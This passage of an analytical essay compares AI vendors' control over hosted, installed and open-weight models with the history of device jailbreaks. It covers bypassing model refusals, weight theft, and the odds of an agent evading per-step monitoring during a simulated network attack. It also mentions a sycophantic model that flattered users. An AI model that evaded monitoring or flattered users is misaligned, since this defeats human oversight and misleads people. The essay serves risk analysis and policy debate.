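A vendor has the most influence over a model before it releases the weights. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, by training versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI found that these versions stayed below the level it classes as high risk, and that existing open-weight models came close to the altered model's results on most of the biology tests.

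OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method. One of them, the research organisation METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent ones.

A test like this is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests. But it shows only what OpenAI's staff could achieve with the methods of 2025. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people make released models more capable, and this applies even more strongly to published weights, which anyone can keep altering for years. A vendor should therefore leave a wide margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous.

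The vendor can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the data for gpt-oss. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. An attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is harder for specialist biology than for explicit images.

Outsiders can rarely check what a vendor left out. Models with disclosed training data made up more than 79 percent of downloads in 2022 but 39 percent in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Researchers found the abuse images in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data because the dataset was public.

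### How quickly users leave old models

If users soon move to newer models, a vendor can reduce the use of a dangerous model by publishing a better one. Developers can switch quickly. Chinese open-weight models grew from about 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025 to more than half by June 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). Some of that growth came from new use, so it doesn't mean that half the customers switched.

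*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that a model's total downloads rise sharply at launch and begin to level off after several weeks, as fewer people download it. Those who already have the model may go on using it for years.

Stable Diffusion is the clearest case of users staying with an old model. In late 2022 Stability AI released version 2, after removing explicit images from the training data to prevent people from using the model to depict child abuse. Many users protested, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Almost two years later, version 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted a combined 5 million monthly downloads for version 1.5 and a newer version, XL. If the figures for a copy of version 1.5 are a guide, that version accounted for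 more than half of them.

Some people kept using version 1.5 for reasons other than explicit images. It takes little computing power to run, and people had already built hundreds of other models on it. But a safer replacement will mainly attract people who want better results. Those who want exactly what the vendor removed have no reason to switch, and they may be the users the vendor worries about most.

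### The case for open release

A clinic can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. OpenAI argues that such models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3, its much larger hosted model, on a test of health conversations. Users can also adapt open-weight models to a local language or a specialised job.

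People who download a model's weights can also keep using the model after its vendor withdraws it. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, customers lost access within hours, while a model on their own computers would have kept running. Keeping the model helps researchers, who cannot exactly repeat an experiment on a hosted model once the vendor has shut it down. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that the number of papers citing retired hosted models nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. More than half of the recent studies in its sample used at least one open-weight model.

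Releasing a model's weights also limits the abuses that Zittrain and Hoofnagle et al. feared, because the vendor can't raise the price of copies people have already downloaded or remove features they rely on.

### The case against

A vendor that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them to correct a mistake. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within five days, but if it had published those weights, people who liked the flattery could have kept using the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said OpenAI had once recognised that releasing weights was irresponsible but had now "caved under various pressures".

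OpenAI's finding that other open-weight models were nearly as capable is a fair defence of a single release. If existing models already give an attacker almost the same help, one more adds little danger. But if each of ten releases is 5 percent more capable than the best model before it, the last is 63 percent more capable than the best model before the first release, even though each vendor can truthfully say that its own release changed little.

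These models can also harm people who had no part in the choice to run them, such as children depicted in fabricated abuse images. Someone who runs a model at home, by contrast, accepts the risk of its bad advice, much as the insulin pump users accepted their own risks.

The strength of each case depends on the model. Publishing weights is reasonable if the vendor would accept the consequences of a version with no safeguards, because someone will probably make one. For a small model that summarises documents, those consequences are minor. By that standard, Stable Diffusion 1.5's weights should not have been published in 2022, and inspecting its training data before release could have shown why.

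## Whether the record of devices predicts the record of AI

The record of phones, consoles, trucks and satellite terminals suggests a forecast for AI, which rests on five premises:

1. Control lasts where the vendor holds the part that decides.
2. A break spreads cheaply once someone has packaged it for other people.
3. Most users don't bother to escape.
4. Safety therefore depends mainly on how much harm the few who do escape can cause.
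5. AI products resemble devices in these respects.

If all five are true, vendors will keep control of hosted models for as long as they want it, lose control of some installed models, and never regain control of open-weight ones. Most customers of hosted and installed models will stay under vendor control, and most of the danger will come from a small minority. Much of this is probably right, but the claim that few people will escape is the weakest part, because someone refused by a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one within minutes.

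### Who holds the deciding part

Russian soldiers who had Starlink dishes still lost their connection because SpaceX controls access through its network. The Xbox One's lock lasted more than twelve years even though owners had the consoles at home, but Microsoft could not repair it once someone had broken it.

Keeping the part of a product that makes the decisions doesn't help a vendor if those decisions are based on false information. Russia recruited people to register Starlink terminals for it, and Chinese companies used Claude through thousands of false accounts. Vendors therefore control what a product does more reliably than who uses it.

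Customers of a hosted model have nothing to unlock, because the weights, filters and account records stay on the vendor's servers. They do control the wording of their requests, and some find wordings that get past the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. But such a bypass is less durable than a device jailbreak. Anthropic put a new filter in place within three weeks of the government's order, and it applied to every customer at once.

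Nobody can add such a filter to an open-weight model that people run themselves. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, and the testers got past the refusals with little effort, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The vendor of a hosted model can still lose all control of it at once if someone steals the weights. Anyone with a copy could then use it like an open-weight model, and fixing the server would not restore the vendor's control. The closest precedent among devices is the theft of a signing key, but a vendor can sometimes replace a key.

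### Copies that cost nothing

The pocket translator's owners could share the one-time cost of a break, but some breaks also cost money to apply to each product. If *F* is the cost of finding the break, *n* the number of people who use it and *m* the cost of applying it to one more product, then:

cost per user = *F* ÷ *n* + *m*

Breaks don't always spread cheaply, even after someone has published them. Suppose a break costs $1 million to find and 100,000 people use it, so each person's share of the research is $10. If every device also needs $150 of work on its circuit board, the total is $160 per person, which will put many people off. If the break is a download, the total stays at about $10. The Xbox One's break requires work on each console's circuit board, while Denuvo's breaks are downloads.

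Weights are even easier to spread. Unlike modifying a console, copying weights produces another complete product, so one dishonest employee of one customer could supply the whole world. The escape rate would then be of little use, because a single escape among a million customers might be the only one that mattered.

Copying a model is free, but running the largest models requires data-centre hardware, which most people would have to rent from a company that can turn them away. This slows the spread of copied models. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were matching the best models of a year or less before. A particular stolen model may need too much hardware to run in most homes, but a smaller model with similar abilities will probably reach them soon afterwards.

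### Who bothers to leave

Owners removed the emissions controls from roughly one in ten heavy diesel pickups, while only about one in 73 Wiis ran homebrew software, probably because the truck owners had more to gain and less to lose.

Switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one takes little effort and usually carries no penalty. The main loss is quality. If open-weight models are nearly as good, AI customers should behave more like truck owners than like Wii owners.

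So far, ordinary users and developers have behaved differently. Only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users were still choosing GPT-4o each day when OpenAI retired it, which suggests that most people take whatever model the vendor puts in front of them. But Chinese open-weight models went from about 2 percent to more than half of OpenRouter's traffic in about a year. Price is an obvious reason. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed one at 60 percent of the price. (A closed model is one whose weights the vendor keeps private.)

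Most of these developers were probably not trying to avoid a safeguard, but they are now outside the original vendor's control. Jailbreaking a phone takes effort, so a high jailbreak rate at least indicates that many owners want something the vendor forbids. A developer may change AI models to save money, however, and a vendor that loses a customer can't easily tell whether the customer wanted a lower bill or fewer refusals. It is therefore reasonable to guess that most people using a chatbot don't bother to escape the vendor's control, but this is a poor guess about developers.

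### How far behind the open-weight models are

People who switch to an open-weight model get one that is months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. Mozilla compared the length of task that the two kinds of model can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) looked only at hacking, as AISI did. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites a longer estimate of the lag from CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre.

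| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days, or 177 for the best American open-weight model |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, cited by FutureSearch | DeepSeek V4-Pro only | 8 months |

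The estimated lag depends heavily on the test. AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI's estimate for the same model was eight months. The lag also depends on the date, because it grows every day until the next open-weight release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. These estimates all exclude models that companies have built but not released.

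Open-weight models can be only a short time behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models."

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from around three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The longer history suggests that the lag has shrunk. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that open-weight models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5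 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, but matched GPT-4o within about seven months of its release.

In June 2026 the US government thought Fable 5 risky enough to take it offline for 18 days. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model, which had the same general score as Fable 5 in Raschka's figures. The comparison is imperfect because the government was concerned about hacking, and a general score is weak evidence of hacking ability. Still, a vendor's control over a hosted model probably delays the spread of most abilities by months, and rarely by years.

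A delay of that length was enough for PC games, which lose little to piracy after twelve weeks. With AI it is enough only if people use the time to prepare. AISI says defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

### People who want to do harm

On most devices, people escape the vendor's control to get features, savings or free games. Some people who want to escape an AI vendor's control intend to do harm, and a safeguard that works on everyone else may only redirect them.

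Suppose a vendor's safeguards stop a share *b* of the people who would misuse its hosted model. A share *s* of those people turn to an open-weight model, which lets them do a fraction *k* of the harm they had planned. The safeguards then prevent this share of the total harm:

*b* × (1 − *s* × *k*)

If the safeguards stop 90 percent of these people, and half of those stopped switch to an open-weight model that is half as useful to them, the safeguards prevent about 68 percent of the harm. If 90 percent of those stopped switch and the open-weight model is 90 percent as useful, that falls to 17 percent, even though the safeguards still stop the same share of people. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of *s* or *k*, but they show how much the value of a hosted model's safeguards depends on products the vendor doesn't control.

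Some attackers evidently prefer hosted models to open-weight ones. In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it suspected of working for China had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, according to SC Media. Open-weight models existed at the time, so the attackers presumably accepted the risk of detection to use a better model. As long as the best models are hosted, their vendors will have a chance to catch such attackers.

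Stricter safeguards also turn away honest users. SC Media reports that Anthropic may begin blocking suspicious requests as they arrive, which it expects to "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". A security team that needs help during an attack can't wait for an appeal. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic quoted in the article, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

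Papadatos is probably right about the speed, at least for hospitals with small technical staffs. But withholding the next open-weight model won't help a hospital that a hosted model has refused. Regulation could also make matters worse if it covers only closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones, which attackers would turn to when refused.

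### Agents that finish before anyone stops them

Samsung had months to get its dangerous phones back because most of them had not yet caught fire. An AI agent can do all its damage in one night, and a correction the next morning would only stop it from happening again.

With a hosted model, the vendor at least has a chance to intervene, because the agent has to call the model at each step. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. If the vendor's monitoring had an independent 5 percent chance of detecting the attack at each step, an agent would complete all 32 steps undetected about 19 percent of the time (0.95³²). With a 10 percent chance per step, it would do so about 3 percent of the time.

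The chances are probably not independent, since a disguise that fools the monitoring once will often fool it again, so the true figures would be worse. The monitoring also has to be automatic and able to interrupt the agent, because an attacker needs much less time than the three days or so that people took to notice the new GPT-4o was flattering users.

Nobody outside the organisation running an installed or open-weight model sees an agent's steps, unless the agent uses an outside service that does its own monitoring. Devices are therefore a poor guide to how quickly agents can cause harm, though a better one to who will be able to stop it.

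### What an old copy is worth

AI models go out of date quickly, which should help vendors keep control over customers who have installed models. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a new model can complete tasks about four and a half times as long as a year-old model can. Customers who break away from the vendor would miss that improvement, as would anyone running a stolen copy.

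An old model becomes worse only in comparison with newer ones, and some users do not need the latest model, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5. An old model should become less useful for breaking into computers if defenders fix the flaws it can find. Ageing will therefore reduce the number of people who use an escaped model more than it will reduce the harm the remaining users can do.

### AI on both sides of the lock

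The device record comes mostly from years when people looked for flaws by hand. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so a real attack through the public versions would be harder. Even so, AISI had reported only in April that a model had completed a much easier test for the first time.

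Attacking a company network takes some of the same skills as attacking a phone, and experts have already used AI to find flaws in Apple's software. AI raises two terms in the earlier formula for public breaks per year, the number of serious attempts and the chance that each succeeds. It therefore weakens the protection of locks that survived because few people had the skill or patience to attack them.

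Vendors can use the same models to find flaws first, but somebody still has to fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws that its models had found in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Outside security firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms don't explain much of the backlog. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers may still fix more of them.

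Releasing a fix can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Devices have always been exposed while waiting for an update, but attackers used to need scarce expertise to exploit this. The Android delays of 24 days to release an update and 11 more to install it now look more dangerous than they did in 2019.

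AI can also help defenders by proving that software lacks certain flaws, a process called formal verification. Someone specifies exactly what a program must never do, and a mathematical proof then covers every permitted input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which describes a project with the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

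Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why this work suits a language model. A small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model sometimes produces nonsense. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security might stop being a race to fix the next flaw. Galois sells formal verification, and the results so far are narrower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover only chosen parts of each library, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer, so the libraries may have other bugs.

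Device locks are a promising use for proofs that software is correct. The iPhone's Boot ROM is worth proving correct because it has one main job and Apple can't repair it after manufacture. But a proof about software assumes that the chip behaves as designed. Hacking the Xbox One required physical changes to the circuit board, so a proof about the console's code might not have prevented it.

AI's effect on locks will therefore probably depend on when the vendor made the product. Before selling a new phone, a vendor can use AI to find flaws in its code and to prove code correct. Phones already sold keep any mistakes in their permanent code, while attackers' tools improve every year. First breaks of older devices should become more common, and first breaks of the newest devices could become rarer.

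Proofs will do less for AI models themselves. They can help secure the servers that store a hosted model's weights, which matters more as AI gets better at breaking into networks. But proofs can't yet show that a model will refuse harmful requests, because nobody knows how to define a harmful request precisely enough for a proof.

### The forecast for each kind of model

The earlier rough estimate from Anthropic's count put false accounts on hosted models at about 0.02 percent. Allowing for up to fifty times as many gives an upper limit of 1 percent. The number of refused users who switch to an open-weight model is unknown. Switching would matter much less if open-weight models fell two years behind.

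Installed models need separate estimates for alteration and for missed updates. The estimate for alteration ranges from roughly the jailbreak rate for phones to a little above the Wii's homebrew rate. The estimate for missed updates ranges from about 1 percent, the share of cars Tesla's recall had missed after two years, to about a quarter, the share of recent iPhones without iOS 26 after five months. Neither range includes people who run extracted weights on other machines, because nobody can count them.

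In the table, † marks the author's inference.

| | Hosted model | Installed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest device precedent | Starlink terminals † | Game consoles and phones † | None among devices; a published record that its maker can't recall † |
| Likely form of escape | False accounts, and substitution by open-weight models | Missed updates, and extraction of the weights † | Removal of safety training |
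| Expected escape rate | False accounts: 0.01 to 1% †. Substitution: unknown | Alteration: 0.1 to 2% †. Missed updates: 1 to 25% †. Extracted copies: unknown | 100% by definition. Share of users without safety training: unknown |
| What would prove the forecast wrong | An independent count finds that more than 1% of accounts are false, or outsiders run a leading model from stolen weights † | A count finds altered models on more than 2% of devices, or the weights of widely distributed phone models stay private for three years † | A vendor withdraws a popular model, and three months later almost nobody can download or run it † |
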